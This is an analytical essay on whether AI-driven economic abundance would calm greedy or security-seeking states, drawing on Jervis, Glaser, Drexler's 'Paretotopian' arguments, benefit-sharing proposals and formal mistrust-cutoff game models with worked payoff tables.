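# Greedy and Security-Seeking States: Which Motive Can AI Abundance Satisfy?

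## Two reasons states compete, and what AI abundance would change

Theories of international politics that treat states as rational actors distinguish two reasons a state might arm itself, threaten a neighbour or go to war. A greedy state wants something it does not have, such as land, wealth, rank or influence for its ideology, and would make sacrifices or run risks to get it even if it were already safe. A security-seeking state is content with what it has but fears that another state will take it. It would leave the present order alone if it could be sure of its own safety.

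AI abundance is a large, perhaps many-fold, increase in the goods and services an economy can produce as a result of advanced AI. If states fight over scarce wealth, this increase should leave them less to fight over. It is much less clear whether it would also calm states that fight out of fear, because that depends on what causes the fear.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

There is no government above states to enforce their agreements or prevent them from using force. Scholars call this condition anarchy, by which they do not mean chaos. A state that fears invasion has to rely on its own forces and on allies who may not come.

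John Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups that live side by side without a common government have to worry about attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. This cycle can start even if no group wants what another has.

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave the idea its standard form, which is that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. People can usually protect themselves without endangering others, for instance by putting bars on their windows. But Britain, an island that lived on imports, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. When Germany began to build a large navy before the First World War,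 the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was directed against Britain, but thought the British overlooked that their own navy could already threaten German colonies and trade.

Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to show how states that want peace can still fail to get it. Several hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, and each prefers a share of the stag to anything else. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing, so a hunter who suspects that a companion will leave does better to leave too. Two security-seeking states are in the same position. Each prefers mutual disarmament to every other outcome but may arm anyway, because the worst outcome is to be the only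 one disarmed. A greedy state may prefer above all to be armed while its rival is not. Its game is then closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the players have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect.

### The offence-defence balance

The severity of the trap depends a good deal on geography and military technology. Jervis defined the offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He split this into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike first or to wait. Arms races are hard to avoid when attack is cheaper than defence. If the side that strikes first has the advantage, a crisis can turn into a war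 that neither side wanted, because each knows that the other is also tempted to strike.

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as which one actually does. Before 1914 most European leaders expected attack to succeed quickly. They signed up allies in advance, reacted strongly to each other's military spending and planned to move first once war looked likely. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis remarked that if the combatants had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for the enemy's territory.

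His second variable was whether a state can tell forces meant for defence from forces meant for attack. His hopeful example was the missile submarines of the 1970s, which could retaliate against cities but were of little use for hunting other missile submarines. Each superpower could therefore build them without endangering the other's. Land-based missiles could do both jobs, so a rival could infer little from their number. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

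| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive forces look alike** | The worst case: states that want only safety have to act like aggressors | A security dilemma exists, but rivals can often be safe at the same time; Jervis thought most of history closest to this |
| **Defensive and offensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, though aggression is possible; a rival's purchases give warning | The safest case |

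A shift towards the offence does not always make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, welfare is highest when the defence is strong, because a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack. Welfare falls as the offence gains strength, but partly recovers when the offence becomes very strong.

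### Motives, means and information

Jervis wrote mostly about states that would be content to keep what they have. *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), by the political scientist Charles Glaser, also covers states that want more. In Glaser's theory, a state's best strategy depends on its own motives, its material situation and what it knows about its rival's motives.

A state's material situation includes its power, meaning the resources it can turn into military forces, and the offence-defence balance. Glaser thinks it a grave mistake to look at power alone, because an ocean or a nuclear arsenal can protect a state from a much richer rival. Information matters because a state usually has some idea of what its rival wants but can't be sure. His example, in the magazine GW Research (2011), is that the United States worries far more about a possible Iranian bomb than about Britain's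 well-established nuclear arsenal. Cooperation is less risky when a rival is probably security-seeking, and a rival that cooperates in return gives some evidence of good intentions.

Glaser concludes that anarchy does not generally force major powers to compete. Depending on conditions, a security-seeking state's best option may be restraint, an arms race, or even war. He agrees with defensive realists, who hold that restraint can often keep states safe, and disagrees with offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer, who hold that every great power must seek as much power as it can.

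Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, also objects that Glaser's theory is normative rather than explanatory, because it sets out what a rational state should do, which may not be what states do. The objection has some force, and some of the evidence for it comes from Glaser. He judges that states made themselves less secure in three cases where better alternatives were available: Germany's naval race with Britain, Japan's naval race with the United States in the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s. So the theory can show what AI abundance would give a government reason to do, but not whether the government would do it.

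### What counts as greed

*A U.S.-China Grand Bargain?* (Glaser, 2015) calls a state "greedy" if it values changing the status quo for any reason other than security. That reason may be wealth, but it may also be a nationalist claim to land, great-power status, the spread of an ideology or the ambitions of an authoritarian leader.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) uses the word "greedy" because the usual terms, "expansionist" and "aggressive", don't distinguish states that expand for gain from states that expand for safety. France in 1799 is a good example of a state expanding for safety. According to Jervis, its leaders wanted to keep what the Revolution had already won and sought no new conquests, but they believed that only an offensive could break up the coalition against them, so France invaded other countries.

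Greed comes in degrees, as Glaser (1992) pointed out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, and it may have a limit. A state that wants only one disputed province becomes a security-seeking state within its new borders once it gets that province. A state with unlimited aims would take the same province and be better placed to demand the next. Abundance could satisfy greedy states only if enough of them have limited aims and want things that a larger economy can supply.

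### Why the difference matters for policy

The two motives call for nearly opposite responses. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, which is to deter it by building up military advantages, making one's resolve plain and weakening the rival's economy and political position. If the rival is frightened, the same measures confirm its fears, so it is better to favour defensive forces, hold back where that is safe and negotiate limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set such limits. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up most missile defences because a state that could block retaliation would have left its rival without a deterrent.

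Governments have misjudged their rivals' motives in both directions. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed in a Senate hearing that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty, much as only burglars need fear a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved that the Soviets planned aggression, but a state that was merely frightened would have objected too. The British made the opposite mistake with Hitler. They treated Germany as a country with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because they thought needless fear had helped cause the First World War. Jervis observed that this policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the status quo, but Hitler's Germany did not accept it, and the policy was a disaster.

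Some states are both greedy and insecure. Glaser argued in 1992 that existing models overlooked these states, which he now calls mixed. They are hard to deal with because the military strength needed to deter their greed also makes them more afraid, while reducing that strength to reassure them can tempt them to expand. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* allows that restraint may still reduce a mixed state's fear enough to outweigh the loss of military strength. One-sided concessions have no such benefit against a greedy state that is already secure.

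Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is Glaser's main example. Many analysts trace the war to causes inside Russia: Vladimir Putin's beliefs about Ukrainian history and an imperial nationalism that much of the public shares. They regard the Kremlin's complaints about NATO as a pretext. If they are right, the West should have done more to deter Russia, and enlarging NATO was sound policy.

Others point to NATO's eastward expansion, its promise in 2008 that Ukraine would one day join, and the military and political ties that followed. They argue that Russia was afraid and invaded to keep the alliance from coming closer. A variant of this view is that NATO was the greedy side, because it expanded to spread democracy and Western influence, which had little to do with its members' safety, and that Russia reacted. The invasion alone cannot settle the dispute, since either a greedy state or one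 afraid of encirclement could have ordered it. Settling it requires evidence about what Russian leaders wanted before NATO's promise and what they would have accepted instead of war, and people who know the record well still disagree about both.

Glaser suggests that both camps may be partly right. Russia may have had designs on Ukraine well before Ukrainian membership of NATO was in view, and the prospect of membership may then have made it fear for its security as well. If so, the West probably never had a good option. Giving up on enlargement might have delayed an invasion without preventing it, while admitting Ukraine would have made Russia less secure. NATO instead offered the prospect of membership but did not admit Ukraine, which may have frightened Russia without deterring it.

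### Where a larger supply of goods would act

AI abundance is most directly relevant to greed for wealth. Jervis noted that a state is less tempted to exploit another when it sees other ways of reaching its goals, and a state that can make far more at home has less need to seize factories or mines abroad. The technologist Eric Drexler extends this logic, arguing that abundance would remove most of the reward for conflict. But the motives that analysts attribute to Putin, a view of Ukrainian history and a wish to restore an empire, are not demands for goods.

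Fear also has some material causes. In the stag hunt, a man who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions, whereas well-fed hunters can wait. States also seize territory to protect their supplies. Jervis counted this among the reasons for Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War, and he thought the motive would disappear if an international authority could guarantee access to supplies. An economy able to produce its own substitutes might have a similar effect without such an authority.

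Other effects run the opposite way. Resources that raise living standards can also pay for weapons, so abundance adds to power in Glaser's sense. If two rivals grow at the same pace, neither gains on the other, but if one grows faster, the other has a new reason to be afraid. Jervis also thought the security dilemma is milder when arming means giving up things a country urgently needs at home. Abundance would weaken that restraint.

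Information seems to be the part of Glaser's theory that abundance can change least. When two rivals both grow rich, neither learns more about what the other wants. Even if a state judged its rival's current leaders correctly, it could not be sure of their successors, whom no government can bind. Formal models represent this doubt as mistrust, the probability that one state assigns to its rival being greedy. Abundance could still lower mistrust indirectly, if it really satisfied greedy states and their rivals could see that it had. Its effect on fear therefore depends partly on how much of what greedy states want can be produced by an economy.

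## The case that abundance removes the reward for conflict

Eric Drexler, now a researcher at RAND Europe, has made the most developed case that abundance would leave rivals with little reason to fight over wealth. He calls the futures he envisions "Paretotopian", meaning that almost everyone alive today, including rival governments, would strongly prefer them to the present. The term draws on the economic concept of a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

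Drexler (2018) presented the argument in a talk in London and has developed it in a series of essays since 2024. He argues that even a selfish state, if it expects total resources to grow enormously, should care a great deal about safely getting a decent share and much less about whether that share is half or nearly all.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold increase

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) starts with two actors who divide one unit of resources. If the total is fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. If the total grows by 50%, both can gain, but a greedy actor can still get more by taking most of it. Suppose each starts with 0.5 and A then takes 90% of the new total of 1.5. B falls to 0.15 and has a strong reason to resist.

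If A takes the same 90% share after a thousandfold increase, B has 100 units despite A's greed, which is 200 times what it had at the start. B's worry now is being shut out of the increase altogether.

Drexler puts normal world growth at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, a 50% increase takes about twelve years and a thousandfold increase takes about two centuries, further ahead than any leader plans. If AI brought a thousandfold increase within a leader's planning horizon, that leader would be deciding whether to share or grab the whole gain, a choice governments have not faced before.

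He adds that greed is risky. A state that tries to take nearly everything gives the others a reason to combine against it, and a war could destroy what everyone hoped to share. A state is more likely to get what it asks for if the others consider the request roughly fair. In the 2018 talk, he predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd once everyone expected great abundance.

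Drexler's case is also stronger because some wants can be fully satisfied, and because one person's use of information leaves just as much for everyone else. The poor can also gain without the rich losing their rank. He imagined billionaires building starships while the world's poorest people had only orbital spacecraft. He concedes that abundance does less for people who care about rank itself, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem.

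### How much a grab is worth

Drexler usually measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same amount. His diagrams show the general shape of the argument, while the figures in the table are this reference's own calculation. They compare logarithmic utility with a utility that levels off, u = −1/c, where c is a state's resources. Both sides start with c = 0.5, and a state that tries to grab more and fails ends up with c = 0.05.

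| | Fixed total | 50% increase | 1000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Logarithmic utility** | | | |
| Gain from sharing equally | 0 | 0.41 | 6.9 |
| Extra gain from taking 90% instead of 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Loss from falling from an equal share to 0.05 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Chance of success needed to justify a grab | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| **Utility that levels off (−1/c)** | | | |
| Gain from sharing equally | 0 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
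| Extra gain from taking 90% instead of 50% | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.0009 |
| Loss from falling from an equal share to 0.05 | 18 | 18.7 | 20 |
| Chance of success needed to justify a grab | 95% | 97% | 99.996% |

Under logarithmic utility, moving from a 50% to a 90% share adds 0.59 to a state's utility whatever the size of the total, because 90% is always 1.8 times 50%. Abundance therefore leaves the absolute gain from grabbing the larger share unchanged, but makes it smaller relative to the gain from sharing. The extra gain from grabbing is larger than the whole gain from sharing when the total grows by 50%, but less than a tenth as large when the total grows a thousandfold.

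Drexler addresses this difficulty in a footnote. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year could be offered a choice between $100,000 and $200,000 a year, or between $100 million and $200 million. Under logarithmic utility, both differences have the same value. Yet most people would care far more about the first, because either of the larger sums would change their lives. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the person's current situation, and that a single formula can't capture this across such a range of wealth.

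A utility function that levels off gives a similar result without changing the viewpoint. With u = −1/c, the extra gain from grabbing falls from 0.89 to 0.0009, because a state with 500 units already has almost all the utility that resources can give it. The strength of Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. They probably lose it fast for a household's consumption, but may not for a government that wants to outspend a rival on weapons, because the value of its resources depends on how much the rival has.

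Drexler's footnote adds the condition that leaders must, in effect, make one decision about the whole increase. Suppose instead that the thousandfold increase comes as ten doublings and the two sides bargain afresh over each. Under logarithmic utility, sharing a doubling equally is worth 0.69 to each side, and a side that takes 90% of the new total gains another 0.59. That extra gain is nearly as large as the gain from sharing, and it is the same at the tenth doubling as at the first. Governments that look only a few years ahead could go through the whole expansion without facing the choice that Drexler describes.

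Drexler's argument also explicitly requires leaders to understand the prospect of this expansion before it arrives, and in 2018 he thought that serious policy discussion had no place for it. A finance minister who expects ordinary growth would still reason as in the 50% case.

### What happens to the fear of losing

In the rows for falling to 0.05, the loss rises from 18 to about 20 under the utility that levels off, and quadruples under logarithmic utility. The larger loss discourages attack, since a state that already expects a comfortable share would need to be almost certain of winning before it risked that share in a war. But the possible victim also has more to lose. If it thinks there is some chance that its rival will attack anyway, out of a desire for rank or territory, abundance gives it no reason to feel safer. Formal models of mistrust show how large that chance must be before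 a state that wants only safety stops acting peacefully.

A state also loses much less utility by arming when resources are abundant. With u = −1/c, a state that spends a tenth of its resources on weapons loses 0.22 when it has 0.5 units and only 0.0002 when it has 500. A fearful state would face about the same danger as before, but it could arm against that danger with almost no sacrifice. Its rival would then have to judge what the new weapons were for.

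Much depends on what a winner would leave the loser. If the winner took 90% of a thousandfold total and left the loser 100 units, the loser would give up only 0.008 in purely material terms compared with an equal share, and would live far better than any country does today. But a disarmed state cannot make the winner keep such a promise, and it may reasonably expect something closer to 0.05. A larger total does not remove the fear of being at another state's mercy.

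Drexler accepts this in his later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he writes that "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." He thinks that to escape the security dilemma, states also need confidence that their defences work and a way to check that others are not about to strike.

### Drexler's answer on security

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler states that defences can be stable even if one side has far more resources than the other, and that one actor's resources need not threaten another. He calls this conclusion important but leaves the argument for it outside the essay's scope. Four months later, in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he outlined how this might work.

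Advanced AI would let a country design, build and deploy complicated systems quickly and in very large numbers. Rivals would use this capacity to build enough defences to make attack pointless, and would verify that neither was building the means to attack. Drexler thinks it is misleading to ask whether a technology favours defence, because the question assumes roughly equal numbers of attacking and defending systems. A weapon that would beat one defensive system may be useless against a thousand.

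For verification, Drexler relies on what he calls structured transparency, meaning negotiated rules about who can learn what. Inspectors might be able to confirm, without learning how a weapon works, that it cannot do certain things. He hopes this will move the great powers from the worst of Jervis's four situations to the safest.

But a country could use the same factories to build a thousand attacking systems, so Drexler's defences overwhelm attack only if the rivals agree to build defensively and can verify that they have. A frightened state therefore needs a good deal of cooperation from the rival it fears before the defences are in place, when cooperation is hardest. Drexler proposes small steps, each of which lowers the risk a little and gives both sides some practice in verification.

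The expected order of events makes this harder. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler expects provably secure software first, then structured transparency, then enormous productive capacity. Verifiable defence on an overwhelming scale comes last because it depends on the other three. States could therefore go through a period when they can mass-produce weapons but do not yet have the defences. Having transparency first would help, and Drexler thinks fast progress could shorten the gap without changing the order.

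In the same essay, Drexler's main reason for thinking that states would try is that no government can be confident of winning an AI arms race. It does not know what its rival has discovered or stolen, or how a war between two AI-equipped militaries would go. Confidence would also be dangerous, because a nuclear power that believed it was about to lose might strike first, perhaps with high-altitude explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres without directly killing anyone. Drexler wants governments to have plans ready for a late pivot to defence, once the risks are obvious enough to break the existing consensus, but he does not ask them to stop competing today.

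Drexler's forecasting record is a reason for some caution about what AI will make technically possible. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, recalled that in 1995 he expected complete nanotechnology assemblers and the revival of frozen bodies by 2026. The guide's author replied that Drexler is worth reading for what could be built and has mostly stopped predicting when. This reply is a fair defence of the argument about incentives, which is conditional on abundance arriving. It helps less with defensive stability, because there the doubt is about what could be built.

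### The payoff matrix and coercive cooperation

Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) presents the choice facing two great powers as a payoff table. Each can either cooperate, by seeking stable defence, or seek domination. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

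Cooperation is worth almost as much as victory because a share of an abundant world is worth almost as much as the whole. Nobody can predict the outcome of an arms race. Drexler thinks that informed, rational states that had confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. In his view, actual states fail to do so mainly because they do not believe stable defence is possible. They rule out cooperation as impractical and refuse to submit, so an arms race is the only option they take seriously.

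The payoffs alone do not support such a hopeful reading. If B cooperates, A gets 95 by cooperating and 100 by seeking domination. If B seeks domination, A loses 100 for certain by cooperating and has at least some chance of doing better by seeking domination too. A therefore does better by seeking domination whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a stag hunt. The five-point gain from domination is small, but it is enough to create the dilemma if neither side can see what the other is doing.

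Verification could change A's incentives. Suppose B can respond in time if it catches A breaking the agreement, so that a failed attempt leads to an arms race. Suppose also that the arms race is worth zero, halfway between winning and losing. A then gains from breaking the agreement only if its chance of escaping detection is above 95%, so even fairly poor inspection would deter it. Abundance matters here because it raises the value of cooperation. If cooperation were worth only 50, A would gain from breaking the agreement whenever its chance of escaping detection was above 50%.

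Drexler admits in a footnote that the small gap between 95 and 100 reflects only material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or of recovering sacred national soil. If such satisfactions raised the value of victory from 100 to 125, a 76% chance of escaping detection would be enough to tempt A. To deter A, inspectors would have to catch about one violation in four instead of one in twenty. Inspections that deter A might still not reassure B, which loses 100 whenever a violation succeeds.

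Researchers disagree about whether victory would be as complete as the matrix assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, could completely dominate the losers, and they hold that cooperation would deliver most of the benefits that racing promises. On their view, both the prize for winning and the danger of losing are smaller. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues instead that the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The essay calls this speculative, but even a modest chance of it would alarm whoever was behind.

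If one side sees the case for stable defence and the other does not, Drexler proposes "coercive cooperation", in which the side that understands presses its rival towards an arrangement that would benefit both. It should rely more on warnings than on threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may not believe, while a warning points to a danger that exists anyway, such as an uncontrolled arms race ending in national destruction.

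He also argues that a rival that understands the offer and still refuses it signals possible hostile intent, so further military preparations are a natural response. Connally and Acheson made a similar argument in 1949, when they thought that only an aggressor could object to NATO. Drexler's version is more careful because it applies only to a rival that knows stable defence is feasible. But a government cannot easily tell whether a rival that understands the offer refuses it because it wants to dominate or because it suspects a trick.

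### Offering rivals a share

The matrix assumes that a cooperating state will receive its share. Several recent proposals aim to arrange this in advance, but they address different motives.

Some arguments for sharing abundance are not mainly about rivalry. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds that include human rights and the unfairness of letting people's prospects depend on where they are born. This might persuade a rich country to share, but it would not show a suspicious government that the sharing will continue. The argument from human rights also weakens once people's basic needs are met, so it gives little reason to share with a wealthy rival.

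*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also covers strategic reasons for sharing. A leading state can share money, access to AI systems, or the chips, data and expertise for building them. If a country believes it will receive some of the gains even if another country develops the technology first, it has less to lose from losing the race and less reason to take risks. Sharing the technology itself can have the opposite effect, because it narrows the gap and a country that had given up may decide it can win. Sharing money is less likely to have this effect and addresses greed for wealth, but it does little for a country that fears the leader's weapons.

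In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies, probably American, develop AGI and sell shares around the world, including to the governments and citizens of rival powers. A single country might hold up to 20%, for example. Governments would promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Bostrom describes the existing situation as an imperfect version of this model and does not put the proposal forward with great conviction.

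Bostrom's proposal mainly addresses greed for wealth. It also deals with one difficulty in Drexler's argument, that a leader may not believe in a thousandfold increase or may doubt that anyone will share it. Such a leader can still see the value of a shareholding today. Bostrom expects that no quantity of resources would fully satisfy the many actors who care about their position relative to others.

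Bostrom also does not expect shareholding to end rival states' fear. The American government might restrict sales of the most capable systems, and faster growth in one country would probably bring greater military power. China might therefore continue its own projects even if it owned a large stake and trusted the United States to respect it, though Bostrom thinks the stake could make those projects somewhat less urgent. Voting shares would address insecurity more directly than dividends, because they would give rivals some influence over what the company builds. So would placing the company's data centres in several countries, because each government could seize those on its territory if the United States broke its promises.

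Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, distinguishes benefit-sharing, which gives another country something valuable without much changing the balance of power, from power-sharing, which does change it. Providing money or medical technology is usually benefit-sharing, while granting a say over the most advanced models, or unmonitored access to them, is power-sharing. Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade China to stop developing advanced AI, because the United States could later break the agreement and keep the technology. A greedy state might accept payment, but a security-seeking state would want something that protects it if the payments stop.

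Proposals for sharing power go further. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that a model can be copied at almost no cost. If the United States and China gave each other every new model, neither could gain a decisive military advantage from having the best one, though the commentary calls the simplest version of this idea naive. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran early communications satellites. The project would ideally have a monopoly on developing AGI, and its rules would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Both proposals address the fear of falling behind, but they would also give a greedy member more power unless the arrangement restricted how members could use it.

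A promise to share is hardest to believe when one country is far ahead, which is also when the promise matters most. Justen suggests some familiar ways to make promises credible, such as treaties, inspections, valuable assets held in escrow, and small reversible steps, but these depend on the leader having something to lose by breaking its word. If AI gave one country overwhelming wealth and protection even from nuclear attack, it could break almost any agreement and lose little. A rival that foresaw this might refuse a generous offer, or attack the leader's data centres while it still could, even if it wanted only its own safety and the leader fully intended to share.

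## How doubt about a rival's motives keeps fear alive

Two security-seeking states that know each other's motives have little reason to fight. Randall Schweller (1996), in *Neorealism's Status Quo Bias*, made this point against theorists who assume that all states want only safety and still expect them to compete. If no state wants to expand and all of them know it, none has anything to fear and there is no security dilemma. Rosato, in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues instead that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

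Formal models fall between these positions. Some states in them really are greedy, as Schweller thought necessary, but no state can tell whether its rival is. Each state starts with an estimate of the probability that its rival is greedy and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The models can then show how low that estimate must be for a state that wants only safety to risk being peaceful.

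### The mistrust cutoff

Andrew Kydd turned Jervis's argument into a game of this kind in 1997 and developed it in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give a simple version. Two states choose at the same moment whether to be peaceful or to attack, where "attack" could also stand for an aggressive arms build-up. Each state is either security-seeking or greedy, and only that state knows which. Greedy states always attack. A security-seeking state has these payoffs:

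| | Rival is peaceful | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | 1 | −l |
| **Attack** | g | 0 |

A security-seeking state gets g if it attacks a peaceful rival and loses l if it stays peaceful and the rival attacks. Here l is positive and g is less than 1, so the state does best by matching whatever its rival does, as in the stag hunt.

Let μ be its mistrust, and suppose that a security-seeking rival would be peaceful. The rival is then peaceful with probability 1 − μ and attacks with probability μ. Staying peaceful is worth (1 − μ) − μl on average, and attacking is worth (1 − μ)g. Staying peaceful is at least as good if

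(1 − μ)(1 − g) ≥ μl, which is the same as μ ≤ (1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

The fraction on the right is the mistrust cutoff. Above it, even a state that would much prefer peace attacks.

Peace requires each state's mistrust of the other to be below the cutoff, so one state's good reputation is not enough. Suppose everyone knows that state A wants only safety, but A attacks because it thinks B is too likely to be greedy. B may also want only safety, but it knows that A mistrusts it, so it expects an attack and attacks too.

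Mistrust below the cutoff makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to attack, for whatever reason, attacking is still its best response, so the game always has a second equilibrium in which both fight.

### What abundance does to the cutoff

The numbers in this part are this reference's own. Suppose an undefended defeat would be a catastrophe for a state (l = 9), and attacking a peaceful rival is worth half as much to it as peace (g = 0.5). Its cutoff is then 0.5/9.5, or about 5%, so it will attack if it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is higher than that.

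If abundance makes conquest much less rewarding and g falls to 0, the cutoff rises only to 10%. If g stays at 0.5 and l falls from 9 to 1, perhaps because better defences make a surprise attack survivable, the cutoff rises to 33%. The loss matters more because this state attacks to avoid the −9 rather than for profit, and making conquest less rewarding doesn't change that loss. With g at 0, the cutoff is 1/(1 + l), so the size of the possible loss limits how far removing the gain can raise it.

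Making every payoff a thousand times larger changes nothing at all, because the factor appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. Abundance matters to a frightened state only if it changes some outcomes more than others. Write P for the payoff from mutual peace, V for attacking a peaceful rival, C for mutual conflict and S for being attacked while peaceful. The cutoff is then

(P − V) / ((P − V) + (C − S)).

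The table starts from the same state as before and adds a gain of 9 to different outcomes.

| | P | V | C | S | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −9 | 5% |
| All payoffs ten times larger | 10 | 5 | 0 | −90 | 5% |
| Only mutual peace brings the gain | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | −9 | 51% |
| A successful attacker gets the gain too | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | −9 | 5% |
| Everyone gets it except a state attacked while peaceful | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | −9 | 3% |

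Abundance helps most in the third row, where any war would wreck the power stations, chip factories and data centres that abundance depends on. A state could then tolerate ten times as much mistrust as before and stay peaceful. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's general point that peace is easier to sustain when it is much more efficient than conflict. Abundance makes no difference in the fourth row, where a state could disarm a peaceful rival quickly and keep its own factories intact. In the last row, a country keeps its wealth if it defends itself but loses everything if it is caught off guard. Abundance then makes a frightened state slightly more likely to attack, because it has more to protect.

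Drexler's matrix has no cutoff as it stands, because a state that prefers 100 from domination to 95 from cooperation is greedy by the definition used here. Suppose losses from conquest reduce the winner's payoff from 100 to 90, and an arms race is worth 0. Cooperation is then the best response to cooperation, but the cutoff is only 5/(5 + 100), or just under 5%, because the state gives up 5 points by attacking a harmless rival and loses 100 by trusting a dangerous one.

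Two changes would help about equally. The cutoff would be 49% if conquest were worth nothing, and 50% if conquest were still worth 90 but defences limited the victim's loss to 5. Removing the gain from conquest does more here than in the first example because defeat in Drexler's figures is about as bad as cooperation is good, whereas the state with l = 9 had nine times as much to lose as to gain. Many governments probably see the destruction of their country as that state would.

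### Fewer greedy states, if their rivals know it

Abundance could also lower mistrust. Suppose 20% of states are greedy, and abundance satisfies nine-tenths of them. The share of greedy states falls to 2%, which is below even the 5% cutoff. Peace between security-seeking states becomes possible, although their own payoffs have not changed.

This works only if governments notice that their rivals have become content. A state that still sees a 10% chance that its rival is greedy will attack just as before, however content the rival has become. The rival must also know that the state has been reassured, or it will expect an attack and strike first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky make the same point about democracies. Democratic leaders may have less to gain from aggression than autocrats do, but this reduces mistrust only if it is "broadly recognized".

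Recognition may come slowly, because much mistrust comes from history rather than present scarcity. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Besley and Reynal-Querol (2014), who found that parts of Africa exposed to conflict between 1400 and 1700 had more conflict and less trust after independence. They also cite DellaVigna and colleagues (2014), who found more votes for extreme Croatian nationalists and more anti-Serb graffiti in Croatian villages that happened to receive nationalist radio broadcasts meant for Serbs. Both studies concern groups of people rather than governments, but given their findings, growth alone seems unlikely to eliminate old suspicions.

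It may also matter whether abundance removes greed or only weakens it. In another of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's games, one state is known to be greedy and would attack if it could get away with it. The other wants to retaliate only against real attacks but sometimes mistakes a harmless act for one. The greedy state attacks just often enough to leave the defender undecided about whether to retaliate. If it never attacked, the defender would dismiss every alarm as false, and the greedy state could then attack safely. Attacking would not be worthwhile if the greedy state always did it, because the defender would always retaliate.

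How often attacks occur depends on the defender's payoffs, not the attacker's. If abundance makes conquest less tempting but still attractive, the defender retaliates less often and attacks remain as frequent as before. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this to heavier fines, which by the same logic lead to less policing and the same amount of crime. They call the result extreme and expect both policing and crime to fall under more realistic assumptions. Still, defenders would probably become less vigilant as greed weakened, so attacks would fall by less than they otherwise would.

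### How a few hawks can make everyone arm

In the two-type game, a 1% chance that a rival is greedy does no harm if the cutoff is 5%. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even such a small chance can do harm when states differ by degrees, and formalises an argument Schelling made in 1960.

Two states decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. If neither does, each gets 0. Buying them costs c, which varies from state to state and is private. A state that arms alone gains b, and a state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d. In a later paper, Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, describe the gain as the motive of greed and the loss as the motive of fear. A state whose cost is below b arms whatever its rival does, and can be called a committed hawk. Everyone else would rather that nobody armed. If a state thinks its rival will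 arm with probability p, it arms when

c ≤ (1 − p)b + pd.

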